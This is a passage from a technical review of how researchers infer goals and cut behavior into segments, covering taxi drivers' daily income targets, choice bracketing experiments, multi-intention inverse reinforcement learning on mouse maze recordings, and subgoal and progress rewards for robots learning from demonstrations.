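They also built a model of drivers who value every dollar equally, find each further hour of work harder and consider what they can expect to earn next. They fitted it to the records and used it to simulate shifts. A wage regression like the one from 1997 gave an elasticity of −0.602 on the simulated data, although these drivers had no targets and would work about 7 percent longer if their own pay rose by 10 percent. A negative elasticity in such a regression is therefore poor evidence that drivers have targets. The simulation also produced an effect of recent income, but only for income earned in the seventh hour, while Thakral and Tô found an effect that was strongest for the eighth hour and gradually weaker for earlier ones.

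This does not settle whether real drivers have targets. Thakral and Tô had already controlled for which of 195 neighborhoods each trip ended in, which should remove much of the effect of poor prospects. They also found that an unusually good hour tends to be followed by another good one, whereas Buchholz and colleagues found the opposite. Many drivers also return their cabs to garages in Queens, so some of those who stop after a long trip there may have been on their way home. It is still unclear whether recent earnings change how much drivers want more money or how much they expect to make.

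### Testing directly whether people combine their choices

Researchers using the taxi records must infer preferences and planning periods at the same time, but experiments can separate them. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) describes people as bracketing broadly when they consider the joint consequences of several choices, and narrowly when they consider each choice alone. A driver with a daily target brackets narrowly, treating each day separately.

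The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to make two choices that would both count:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

Seventy-three percent of people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together are $10 better either way, with a 25 percent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the combined odds and amounts for each pair, everyone picked the better one.

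The observer doesn't need to know how these people feel about risk, because anyone who wants more money should prefer the second pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that nearly any attitude to risk will lead a narrow bracketer into such a mistake in some pair of choices. The exception is a person whose willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have. Rabin and Weizsäcker also found that people make these mistakes when real money is at stake.

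Someone who makes a mistake of this kind is not bracketing broadly, but they may be bracketing narrowly or doing something in between. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, therefore tested for both narrow and broad bracketing. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice in a given decision whatever other decisions come with it. A broad bracketer should end up with the same total whenever the combined options are the same, however the experimenter divides them into decisions. In three experiments, on investing, sharing money and shopping, 40 to 43 percent of people made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0 to 16 percent made choices consistent with broad bracketing.

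These results make it more plausible that cab drivers plan one day at a time, but laboratory subjects face a few unfamiliar decisions at once, while drivers face the same decision every day for years. A closer test would give workers unexpected money unrelated to their prospects. Thakral and Tô discuss a field experiment that did this in the morning, and point out that finding no effect on hours would not rule out a target that adjusts during the day. It would be more informative to surprise drivers with a payment late in the shift, when they are in Manhattan with plenty of passengers nearby. Thakral and Tô's model predicts that more drivers would then go home, while the model without targets predicts no change.

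## Mice in a maze, with the same recordings cut in different ways

The dispute about cab drivers is mostly about how far ahead they plan. For mice in a maze, the question is about the reward span, specifically whether an animal has changed what it wants when it stops heading for one place and sets off for another. Several groups have analyzed the same recordings of these mice, and they disagree about whether thirsty mice have a separate goal of exploring.

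Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published the recordings in 2021. The entrance to their maze, next to the home cage, leads to a junction, each junction leads to two more places, and after six choices the mouse reaches a dead end. The maze has 63 junctions and 64 of these end points, for 127 places (nodes) in all. Ten thirsty mice moved freely through the maze for seven hours in the dark. A port at one end point gave them water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice had not been deprived of water and had no port in their maze. Each mouse made more than a hundred trips from the home cage.

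A flat learner does badly here. If it puts a high reward on the port, it predicts that the mouse will stay there, but the mouse drinks and leaves. Each analysis below therefore allows more than one reward function.

### Similar trips and drifting rewards

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change gradually during a trip. The reward of node $s$ at time $t$ is a weighted sum of a few maps:

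$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each map $u_k$ gives every node a fixed reward, and the weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ determines how much that map counts at time $t$. A weight equals its value one second earlier plus a small random change, so large jumps are improbable. The program starts with random maps and weights, then alternates between improving the maps with the weights held fixed and improving the weights with the maps held fixed.

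All the trips share one set of weights, so the reward five seconds into one trip is the same as the reward five seconds into any other. This makes sense only if the trips follow a similar course. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering program to pick out similar trips, measuring the difference between two trips by the number of nodes they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. This left 200 trips by thirsty mice, none of them from an animal's first 25 or so trips. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later gave the length of these trips as about 20 time points, which fits the roughly 4,000 decisions that Ashwood and colleagues mention.

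For the thirsty mice, the method found a "water" map, with a large reward at the port, and a "home" map, with a large reward at the entrance. The fit to trips held out for testing leveled off at two maps, and a third only repeated the water map. For the other mice, the method found a "home" map and, instead of a "water" map, one that Ashwood and colleagues call "explore". The explore map has rewards at many nodes, with a particularly high one near the entrance and a very low one at the entrance itself.

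In the thirsty mice, the weight on water started high and fell, and home became more rewarding than the port after about six seconds. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is a short time for a mouse to tire. The port is six moves from the entrance, so a mouse that covers about one node per second would arrive around the time the reward changes, and the change may simply reflect that the mouse has had a drink.

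The smooth curves also don't show that any mouse changed its goal gradually. Suppose every mouse wants only water until it reaches the port and then wants only to go home, and a fifth of the mice reach the port in each second from the fourth to the eighth. A fifth of them want to go home after four seconds, three fifths after six, and all after eight. A model with one set of weights for all trips would show a gradual shift from water to home, even though every mouse switched instantly.

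### Long stretches and abrupt switches

In *Multi-intention inverse Q-learning for interpretable behavior representation* (2024), Zhu and colleagues modeled the mouse as having one intention at a time and switching abruptly between several. Each intention has its own fixed reward, and the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. According to Ke and colleagues, this analysis also used selected trips of about 20 points.

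Ke and colleagues instead divided the record of nodes that the thirsty mice visited into 238 stretches of 500 points. The total of 119,000 points is about 30 times as many as in the selected trips, although the points in those trips were a second apart and these come from a list of visits. The stretches can begin and end anywhere, even halfway to the port. This probably does little harm, because the model divides each stretch further and the arbitrary cuts occur only once every 500 points.

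The model adds two things to the one from 2024. The chance of switching depends on where the mouse is, and the reward depends on the previous node as well as the present one. The probability of a sequence of intentions $z_t$ together with the actions $a_t$ is then proportional to

$$p(z_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,s_t)$$

Here $\pi_{z}$ is the Boltzmann policy for the reward that belongs to intention $z$. The changing-goal model of people watching a dot in a maze has much the same structure, but those observers could see the three possible targets. With the mice, the program has to learn both what the goals are and when the mouse switches between them.

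When Ke and colleagues fitted the model with three intentions, they found "water" and "home" again, and also "explore", which rewards being anywhere except the entrance. These mice were thirsty, and Ashwood and colleagues had found such a goal only in mice that weren't thirsty. But the new goal isn't purely about exploring. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reward for arriving at the port is 0.7. For a mouse already there, the reward is 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving, which makes sense if the port has just run dry and will stay dry for 90 seconds.

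Ke and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the model on the same stretches with the same number of intentions, leaving out the effect of location on switching, the effect of the previous node on reward, or both. These versions cut the stretches in different places. In one example from the paper, they switch rapidly back and forth and label some segments "water" even though the mouse never visits the port in them. The full model's segments are longer, and its water segments consistently end at about the time the mouse reaches the port.

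This agreement with visible events is encouraging, since the program was not given the port's location, but it is partly inevitable. Once an intention has its reward at the port, that intention explains the mouse's departure poorly, so the model fits the data much better with a cut there. A mouse that planned the whole trip, to have a drink and come home, would produce the same cut. The model cannot represent such a plan, because each intention's policy takes account only of that intention's reward, as if the mouse would never want anything else.

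### Fitting goals and cuts together

If we knew the cuts, we could infer a reward from each set of segments by ordinary IRL. If we knew the rewards, we could work out which one best explains each step. Expectation-maximization deals with not knowing either by alternating between the two problems. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use it in a particularly simple form. Their method, PRISM, has a small neural network that reads the mouse's path so far and gives each intention $k$ a weight $f_k(t)$. The weights at each step add up to one. The procedure is as follows:

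1. Start with a guess at the rewards and at the network's settings.
2. For every step, calculate the probability $w_{t,k}$ that the mouse had intention $k$.
3. Infer each intention's reward again from all the steps, counting each step in proportion to $w_{t,k}$.
4. Adjust the network so that its weights come closer to these probabilities, and return to step 2.

The calculation in step 2 combines the network's weight with how well each intention explains the action:

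$$w_{t,k}=\frac{f_k(t)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_j(t)\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose a mouse can have two intentions, getting water or going home, and it turns away from the water port at a junction. A mouse that wants water would do this with probability 0.2, and one that wants to go home with probability 0.8. If the network gives the intentions equal weight, the probability that the mouse wants water is 0.2, and the model is likely to cut the recording at the turn. If the network gives water a weight of 0.9 because of the path so far, the probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, and the model treats the turn as a probable slip.

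The procedure usually gives each step a probability of belonging to each intention, so a cut is a place where the most probable intention changes. Each round only improves on the previous one, so different starting guesses can lead to different answers.

Ke and colleagues follow the same alternation, but their step 2 also uses what the mouse did later. A forward pass adds up the evidence from the start of the stretch, and a backward pass adds up the evidence from its end. When a mouse takes a corridor that leads both to the port and to other places, their model can use the mouse's later arrival at the port to assign the corridor to "water". PRISM's recurrent network assigns each step using only the path up to that point, but it can retain information over a long time, such as how many times the animal has recently been frustrated.

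### Penalties that set the length of a segment

Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 stretches and added two penalties for changing the network's weights from one step to the next:

$$2.22\sum_{t}\sum_k w_{t,k}\,|f_k(t)-f_k(t-1)| \;+\; 1.48\sum_t D\big(f(t-1)\,\|\,f(t)\big)$$

The first term penalizes each change according to its size. The second adds a penalty for sudden reversals, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In their other experiments, including one with robots, they set both penalties to zero. They give no rule for choosing the two numbers.

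These penalties make the model more likely to miss brief goals. Suppose the network has two intentions and can give them only the weights 0.9 and 0.1, in either order. Reversing the weights adds a penalty of about 4.4, and reversing them back adds another 4.4. The reversal improves the network's fit by 2.2 for each step that clearly belongs to the second intention, so it helps only if the change of goal lasts at least four steps. Without the penalties, one step would be enough. The real network can change its weights more gradually, which makes the limit less strict, but four steps is a long time in a maze where every dead end is six moves from the entrance.

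Sheng and colleagues show one mouse's path under four settings of the penalties, from none to both. They prefer the version with both, in which the segments are coherent and the boundaries line up with visits to the port and the entrance. That is a reasonable way to choose a useful description of the path. But because the penalties helped produce the boundaries, the boundaries aren't independent evidence that mice keep each goal for as long as a segment lasts.

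### How many goals a mouse has

With three intentions, PRISM found "water", "home" and "explore". Sheng and colleagues fitted the model with one to six intentions and tested each version on stretches of the recordings not used for fitting. The table shows the average log probability the model gave to the mouse's actual moves. The last column converts this into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

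| Number of intentions | Held-out fit | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | .42 |
| 2 | −0.76 | .47 |
| 3 | −0.65 | .52 |
| 4 | −0.59 | .56 |
| 5 | −0.55 | .58 |
| 6 | −0.52 | .59 |

They chose three intentions because the task has two obvious goals, drinking and going home, and a third seemed to capture exploration. Their other reasons were that the fit levels off from four and that they wanted to compare their results with those of Ke and colleagues, who had used three. The fit improves more slowly after three but is still rising at six. Going from three intentions to four improves it by 0.059 per step, which makes a 500-step stretch of the mouse's path several trillion times as probable.

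Ke and colleagues faced a similar choice. They tried two to five intentions and describe three as the best fit in their main text, but according to their appendix the fit leveled off only beyond four. The fourth mostly split "explore" into two parts with similar rewards, and they kept three for simplicity. So in both analyses, the number of goals depends on what the researchers found easy to interpret as well as on how the mice behaved.

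PRISM's scores may also overstate the benefit of extra intentions. The network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step, so the network can give more weight to whichever intention makes that action likely. If the held-out scores use these weights, as the description of the method suggests, the model predicts each move using information that includes that move. In the extreme case, four intentions that each favor one of the four possible moves would score almost perfectly and reveal nothing about what the mouse wants. The actual scores are far from perfect, but this effect could explain some of the improvement with each added intention and some of PRISM's lead over the model of Ke and colleagues, which scored −0.73 with three intentions.

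The choice of network also matters. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, the version with three intentions scored −0.87, no better than a single fixed reward. Having several intentions doesn't help unless the model can identify when each one applies.

### Tests with known rewards

Nobody knows a mouse's true reward, so each group also tested its method on simulated animals in a grid of 25 squares. Ashwood and colleagues simulated 200 trips in which the weights on a "home" map and a "water" map drifted as their model assumes. Their method recovered the maps and weights accurately. It fitted the held-out trips equally well with two maps or three.

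Ke and colleagues simulated an animal that switches abruptly between home and water and gets a reward at the water square only for arriving or leaving. All the versions with two intentions fitted better than the one with a single reward. The two versions in which switching depends on location found the right segments reliably, but only the one that also uses the previous square recovered the rewards accurately. A learner can therefore divide the behavior correctly and still get the goals wrong, here because it didn't allow for a reward that the animal can collect only once per visit.

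In the simulation by Sheng and colleagues, an animal heads for one corner but may give up and head for the opposite one. Each time it runs into a barrier, a hidden counter goes up by one, and the chance of switching is 0.15 times the counter, up to 0.9. This is a fair test of memory because you can't tell from the animal's position or current goal how often it has been blocked. PRISM fitted the held-out paths best, and the 2024 model by Zhu and colleagues fitted them almost as well.

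The results for the inferred goals are less clear. Sheng and colleagues measured how far the value of the learned behavior was from the true value, so smaller numbers are better. They write that PRISM had the smallest error for both goals, but their table has a different result for the first one:

| Method | Heading for the first corner | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 | 5.60 |
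| Model of Zhu and colleagues, two intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Single fixed reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single-reward learner recovered the main goal slightly better than PRISM did, and the second goal worse. This is probably because a single reward mostly reflects what the animal does most of the time. PRISM has to assign each step to a goal, and every wrong assignment distorts its estimates of both. Dividing the behavior was still worthwhile here, because the single reward missed the second goal almost entirely.

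These simulations show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but not whether real mice drift or switch, because Ashwood and colleagues simulated an animal that drifts and the other two groups simulated animals that switch.

Ke and colleagues also applied their model to another experiment, in which mice wandered around an empty arena while researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Another program had already divided the movements into short units, or "syllables", such as grooming and sniffing. The model identified five intentions. For two of them, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at .40 and .48, which suggests that those rewards partly reflect something in the animal.

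In this experiment, letting the reward depend on the previous situation made the fit worse, although it had helped in the maze. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because of how they prepared the data. They had kept only the nine most common syllables and merged repeats, so one step might last much longer than the next. If they are right, how they divided the movements affected which theory of the animals' rewards fitted best.

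### The case against boundaries

In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), Wang, Ke and colleagues argue that dividing behavior into separate segments is a mistake. They say behavior changes gradually, so a sharp boundary is artificial and the moments around it are hard to label. They also say an animal can do several things at once, such as sniffing while it walks, which a single label cannot express. Jingyang Ke also led the 2025 study of switching rewards.

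Their alternative describes behavior as a changing mixture of "motifs", patterns that the program learns from how actions change the animal's situation:

$$Q(s,a,t)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}u(t)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers, one for each motif, and $u(t)$ is a list of weights that set how much each motif contributes at time $t$. Several motifs can be active together, and one can fade out while another fades in.

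Wang and colleagues tested this on recordings that tracked eight points on the bodies of freely moving mice 30 times a second. The weights predicted people's labels for the behavior better than three other methods did. Two of those methods also described each moment with 64 numbers, so the advantage does not come just from having a richer description than a single label. Keypoint-MoSeq, a widely used program that assigns single labels, gave the same label to a clip of a mouse turning and a clip of a mouse grooming.

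This is good evidence that body movements blend into each other, but weaker evidence that goals do. A person who remembers their keys on the way to the bus may slow down and turn around in one smooth movement, even though their plan changed suddenly. Ke and colleagues similarly distinguish segments of a few seconds, which they regard as patterns of movement, from longer ones that reflect a decision. The smoothness of the weights is also partly an assumption, because Wang and colleagues, like Ashwood and colleagues, use a prior that makes large jumps improbable.

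Wang and colleagues first divide the maze recordings into "water", "home" and "explore" with the method of Ke and colleagues, then fit one set of weights to each, so their analysis does not test the objection to boundaries. Most of the motifs mattered mainly for a single goal. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of competing motivations, but it could also result from separating the three kinds of behavior beforehand.

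The true rewards are unknown, so they check their inferred rewards by treating the earlier method's reward maps as the truth. They also draw an ideal set of maps, with a reward only at the port for "water", only at the home cage for "home", and a small equal reward everywhere for "explore". Their maps and the earlier ones both correlate with the ideal at about 0.4, and they conclude that their maps match the main features of the earlier ones. This doesn't follow, because two maps that each correlate at 0.4 with a third can correlate with each other at anything from −0.68 to 1. Correlating the two sets of maps directly would have shown how closely they match.

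### Why the analyses disagree about exploration

Thirsty mice appear to have two goals when their rewards are modeled as drifting and three when they are modeled as switching. The analyses also differ in several other ways, so the choice between drifting and switching rewards may not explain the different counts.

| Analysis | Recordings of thirsty mice | How the reward changes | Goals found |
|---|---|---|---|
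| Ashwood and colleagues | 200 similar trips of about 20 points | Drifts, in the same way on every trip | Water, home |
| Ke and colleagues | 238 stretches of 500 points | Switches, depending on location | Water, home, explore |
| Sheng and colleagues | The same 238 stretches | Switches, depending on the path so far | Water, home, explore |
| Wang and colleagues | Segments from the method of Ke and colleagues | Fixed within each kind of segment | The three goals assumed at the start |

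The selection of trips alone may explain the difference. Direct trips to the port and back resemble each other, but a wandering mouse can take a different path each time, so a search for similar trips will tend to leave wandering out. "Explore" still appeared in the selected trips of the mice that were not thirsty, but those mice had no port to run to, so their most similar trips would have been of another kind.

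The shared weights may also have contributed. If thirsty mice explore at different times on different trips, a model with one schedule for all trips will average out the exploration. The number of maps is a less likely cause, at least by itself, because Ashwood and colleagues tried a third map and got a second copy of "water".

To isolate the effect of the cut, someone would have to fit a drifting model and a switching model to the same stretches with the same number of goals, and let the drifting weights follow a different course in each stretch. The closest comparison so far is between Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues, who used the same stretches and number of intentions but different rules for switching. They found the same three goals, so the result doesn't depend on one particular rule. Sheng and colleagues also say their goals match those that Ashwood and colleagues found,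 but they match only if one combines the results for the thirsty mice with those for the other group, which PRISM did not analyze.

None of these studies tests the simpler possibility that the thirsty mice wanted the same things all along. A mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying at the port for the next 90 seconds. It might go home or wander until the port is ready, which would look like a change of goal in a model that includes only its recent locations. A learner could account for the wait by including the time since the last drink in each situation. With 127 nodes and a clock that counts whole seconds from 0 to 90, there would be about 11,600 situations, fewer than the 16,129 combinations of present and previous node in the model of Ke and colleagues.

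Such a learner might still need a reward for exploring, since the mice that had no port and weren't thirsty also explored. It would also have to assume that the mice can judge roughly how long they have been away. But if it explained the recordings as well as three switching rewards do, many of the cuts would mark when the port became empty or full, not when the mouse began to want something else.

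## Robots that learn long tasks from demonstrations

Researchers can't directly observe a mouse's goals, but they can check whether a robot has folded a shirt. They can therefore test a way of dividing demonstrations into segments by training a robot on those segments and counting how often it finishes the task. A high success rate shows that the division is useful, but not that it matches what the demonstrator wanted. For example, rewarding a robot for pulling up beside the car in front may help it learn to parallel park, even though drivers only care about ending up in the space.

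### Why one reward for a long task is hard to learn

*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that sews up wounds. The goal is a small scar, but nobody can measure the scar until long after the stitching. The robot will learn more easily from a reward for each even stitch.

Suppose a task has five stages, and a robot trying things at random gets each one right one time in ten. If the only reward comes at the end, the robot will earn it about once in 100,000 attempts. If each stage has its own reward, and the robot masters a stage after its first success, it needs about 50 attempts to learn the whole task.

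A long task may also require memory. Krishnan and colleagues built a grid with two goals on either side of a narrow passage, where reaching the second goal is rewarded only after the robot has visited the first. In the passage, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to the first goal. A reward that depends only on the robot's location cannot represent this, however much data the learner has.

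### Cuts where the motion changes

Krishnan and colleagues' method, hierarchical IRL (HIRL), finds the cuts without help from a person. It works as follows:

1. Describe each moment of the demonstrations with a list of numbers, such as position and speed. Sort short stretches of these numbers into groups, so that within a group, each moment follows from the one before by roughly the same linear rule. The program chooses the number of groups.
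2. Mark a transition wherever a demonstration passes from one group to another.
3. Pool the transitions from all the demonstrations and cluster those that are close together in space and time. Each cluster is a subgoal.
4. Keep a record of progress $v$, a list with one entry per subgoal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches that subgoal, provided it has already reached the one before.
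5. Run maximum entropy IRL with this record as an extra input.

The reward then has the form

$$r(s,a,v)=f(s,a)^{\top}\theta_f+v^{\top}\theta_s$$

where $f(s,a)$ describes the situation and action, and the learner has to find the weights $\theta_f$ and $\theta_s$. Krishnan and colleagues describe this as a sequence of local rewards, one for each stage. In the formula, however, the weights $\theta_f$ are the same throughout, and the record only adds a bonus for each subgoal reached so far. So this is really one reward for the whole task, with memory added to the situation. The cuts are compatible with a demonstrator who wanted the same thing all along, as the thirsty mice may have done. (A reward machine is a more general way to combine a reward with a record of past events.)

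In the main test, a simulated car with random steering errors had 200 time steps to park between two obstacles. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate subgoals, which corresponded to positioning the car and turning it the right way before reversing. After 1,250 practice attempts, the car succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for IRL without subgoals and 17 percent for a program that copied the demonstrations directly.

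In a harder version, the car could not observe its own speed, so pulling up and backing in could look the same when the car was at the same position and angle, even though they required different actions. After 2,000 attempts, HIRL succeeded 86 percent of the time and the other two methods less than 10 percent.

Most of this benefit came from the subgoals and the record of progress rather than from inferring a reward. Krishnan and colleagues also tried a version that kept both but skipped IRL, and rewarded the car for getting closer to the next subgoal. With speed hidden, its highest success rate at any point in training was 0.934, compared with 0.958 for full HIRL and 0.444 for IRL without subgoals. The inferred reward did make learning faster.

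HIRL was also tested on tasks chosen because it might do badly on them. In a maze with a single route to the goal, it learned 60 percent more slowly than ordinary IRL, which had already found the route. In a pinball game, where the player steers a ball by tilting the table, HIRL made too many cuts in the demonstrations because the ball's motion changes every time it hits an obstacle, even though the player's goal stays the same. The best policy learned with these cuts still earned more reward than the best one from ordinary IRL, 0.722 compared with 0.424, although HIRL learned more slowly overall. Cuts can evidently help a learner even when they don't match the demonstrator's goals.

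### Cuts where the goal seems to change

Michini and How's method assigns each recorded step to the subgoal that best explains the action, rather than looking for changes in motion. A prior like the one in the warehouse model discourages new subgoals. *Nonparametric Bayesian Reward Segmentation for Skill Discovery Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) describes a method that infers a full reward function for each segment instead of a single target. Such methods are called nonparametric because they do not fix the number of goals in advance.

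In the pinball game, such a method should not cut at a bounce if the player's next tilt still suited the same target. Its cuts are therefore more likely to mark changes in what the player wanted. But the method relies on the demonstrator acting efficiently, so it would probably infer a false subgoal from a habitual detour.

These methods also take a lot of computation to run. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that few researchers have applied them to continuous movement, which most robots produce. They propose grouping demonstrations by how the behavior unfolds, then inferring a reward for each group. This makes it easier to tell whether an error comes from the grouping or the reward. The drawback is that two people who pursue the same goal with different movements may end up in different groups.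 HIRL also analyzes behavior before inferring rewards, but it cuts demonstrations into segments instead of grouping whole ones.

PRISM, the method Sheng and colleagues used on the mouse recordings, infers the cuts and the rewards together. They also applied it to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. To make the data manageable, they grouped the camera images into 2,048 typical scenes and the arm's movements into 32 typical actions.

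The average log probability of the actions in held-out recordings rose from −2.52 with one intention to −1.81 with two and −0.82 with six, and showed no sign of leveling off. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 8, 16 and 44 percent for the recorded action.

Sheng and colleagues nevertheless present the version with four intentions, which they name approach/depart, grasp, carry and idle. With five or more, the segments became too brief to name, and the new ones mostly captured small gripper adjustments. As with the mice, the number of goals depends on what the researchers could interpret. The score may also overstate the benefit of extra intentions, because the network's input seems to include the action being predicted.

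Judging by the names, one category includes both moving the arm toward an object and moving it away. These movements look similar but serve opposite purposes, so the category is probably a type of movement rather than a goal. Sheng and colleagues also did not train a robot on the segments, so it is unknown whether dividing demonstrations this way would help a robot finish a task.

### Subgoals supplied by a person

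A person who knows the task can name the subgoals. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), an expert gave a few full demonstrations and then named the subgoals. These were situations that nearly every successful attempt must pass through, such as being in the doorway between two rooms. The learner then tried each stretch between subgoals. If it took too many steps, the expert demonstrated only that stretch again. The learner also used its failures as examples of what to avoid.

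Pan and colleagues tested this in simulated grids of 12 by 12, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 squares, and in a parking task with about 5,000 possible situations. They compared their method with ordinary IRL from full demonstrations, a version in which the expert repeated the whole task whenever the learner struggled, and a version with randomly chosen subgoals. They report that their method needed only a fraction of the demonstration data that ordinary IRL did, but they show the saving only in plots and don't give a number.

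Random subgoals worked in the smallest grid but failed in the 16-by-16 one. Pan and colleagues attribute this to grid size, since a randomly chosen square is more likely to lie near an important one when there are few squares. Where the task is divided therefore matters, at least once the task is large enough. In the largest grid, the learner with expert subgoals initially took slightly longer routes than the one that saw whole demonstrations again.

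Using subgoals reduced the number of demonstrated steps, but it did not necessarily save people time. A shortest-path program produced the demonstrations in the grids, and the comparison does not count the effort of choosing subgoals. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary IRL may also have been at a disadvantage, because it had more data to learn from but the same number of training rounds.

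Subgoals of this kind are almost no evidence of what the demonstrator likes. If every successful route goes through the doorway, people will go through it whether they like it or not. Yet Pan and colleagues argue that the inferred reward should be higher at subgoals than at the situations around them, and that extra demonstrations near the subgoals help achieve this. This helps a robot that has trouble finding the doorway, but it treats a means as an end. If someone opened a second, more convenient door, the robot might keep heading for the old one.

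### Stage labels and elapsed time

In more recent work, people mark the stages of a task in some recordings, and a neural network learns to recognize those stages in new ones. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), for example, uses human annotators to divide recordings of furniture assembly and existing code to divide simulated tasks. The network usually outputs an estimate of progress from 0 to 1, and an increase in that estimate serves as the reward.

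The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through a recording is labeled 0.5. ReWiND, an earlier reward model, does this. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SARM* that this method fails for tasks like folding a T-shirt, because a badly crumpled shirt takes much longer to flatten. They report that with these labels, a fully flattened shirt can score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

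Their own labels start from stages that annotators have marked. Each stage $k$ gets a share of the total progress, $\bar\alpha_k$, equal to the average fraction of the recording that it takes up. If stage $k$ of a recording runs from time $s_k$ to time $e_k$, a frame at time $t$ within it has the label

$$y_t=\sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

Suppose one person flattens a shirt in 30 seconds and folds it in 60, while another takes 120 seconds to flatten it and 30 to fold it. Measured by elapsed time, progress when the shirt is flat is 0.33 in the first recording and 0.80 in the second. With stage labels based on the average fraction of time spent on each stage in these two recordings, it is 0.57 in both.

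This scheme still uses time to set how much each stage counts and how quickly progress rises within it. Someone who fumbles for a while in the middle of a fold therefore appears to be making steady progress.

To test the labels, Chen and colleagues trained robots to imitate 200 hours of recorded T-shirt folding. They used the reward model to give more weight to parts of the recordings where predicted progress increased. The table gives the number of successes in 12 attempts after the longest training.

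| How the robot learned | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings equally | 1 | 0 |
| Imitating only recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighting by ReWiND's progress | 6 | 3 |
| Weighting by SARM's progress | 10 | 8 |

This is the most direct comparison between stages and elapsed time, and it favors stages. But with so few attempts, two equally good robots would show a gap as large as 8 to 3 about one time in ten. SARM also has a separate network for recognizing the stage, so the labels were not the only difference.

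In a related test, the models sorted 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, based on predicted progress. SARM sorted 35 correctly and ReWiND 27.

SARM also comes with two sets of labels. The coarse set has five stages, one of which is folding the shirt. The fine set has eight and divides the folding into five motions. A model trained only on the coarse labels sorted 32 of the 36 attempts correctly, while one trained only on the fine labels sorted 20. But the coarse labels covered 500 recordings and the fine labels covered 200 different ones, and Chen and colleagues attribute the fine-label model's poor result to the smaller and less varied data. To find out which division works better, someone would have to label the same recordings both ways.

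Marking stages separately for every task is also laborious. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 21 basic actions, such as pouring and pulling, that occur in many tasks. One network recognizes the current action, and another uses that information to estimate progress. On recordings of ten tasks, a version without action recognition had an error of 0.034. Adding action recognition reduced the error to 0.026, and letting different groups of actions use different parts of the second network reduced it further to 0.020.

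The progress that SARM2 estimates is, however, elapsed time again. Its training target is the fraction of the recording that remains, with a minus sign:

$$r_t=-\frac{T-t}{T}$$

This is the clock label $t/T$ minus one. Chen and colleagues chose it because it was easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length. The action labels therefore help the model predict the clock, whereas the stage labels in SARM partly replaced it. The action labels also aren't meant to capture goals, since people pour and pull for many different reasons.

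### Progress along a list that the user writes

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating progress from time. Its main example is a robot assembling a model airplane. If the robot keeps misaligning a screw, time passes but the work hardly advances. If it drops the screw, it loses its progress on that step, but the wing it attached earlier stays attached. Annotators therefore mark where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly, and a fixed rule turns these marks into a progress curve.

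Annotators took 1.5 minutes per minute of video to mark a recording this way, and 2.6 minutes to give numerical progress scores directly. Reviewers accepted 90 percent of the marked recordings without changes, and 76 percent of the scored ones. Marking only the ends of subtasks took 1.1 minutes, with 96 percent accepted, but it misses failures within a subtask.

To use the trained model, a person supplies a written list of $K$ subtasks. The model looks at the video, decides which subtask is the first unfinished one, and estimates how much of it is complete. If $k$ subtasks come before it and the estimate is $\hat p$, then total progress is

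$$\hat P=\frac{k+\hat p}{K}$$

An airplane with six of nine subtasks finished and the seventh half done has a progress of 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the user had written the first six subtasks as one, the list would have four items, and the same airplane's progress would be 1.5/4, or 0.38. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the user chooses the order and level of detail, and that progress means progress through that procedure.

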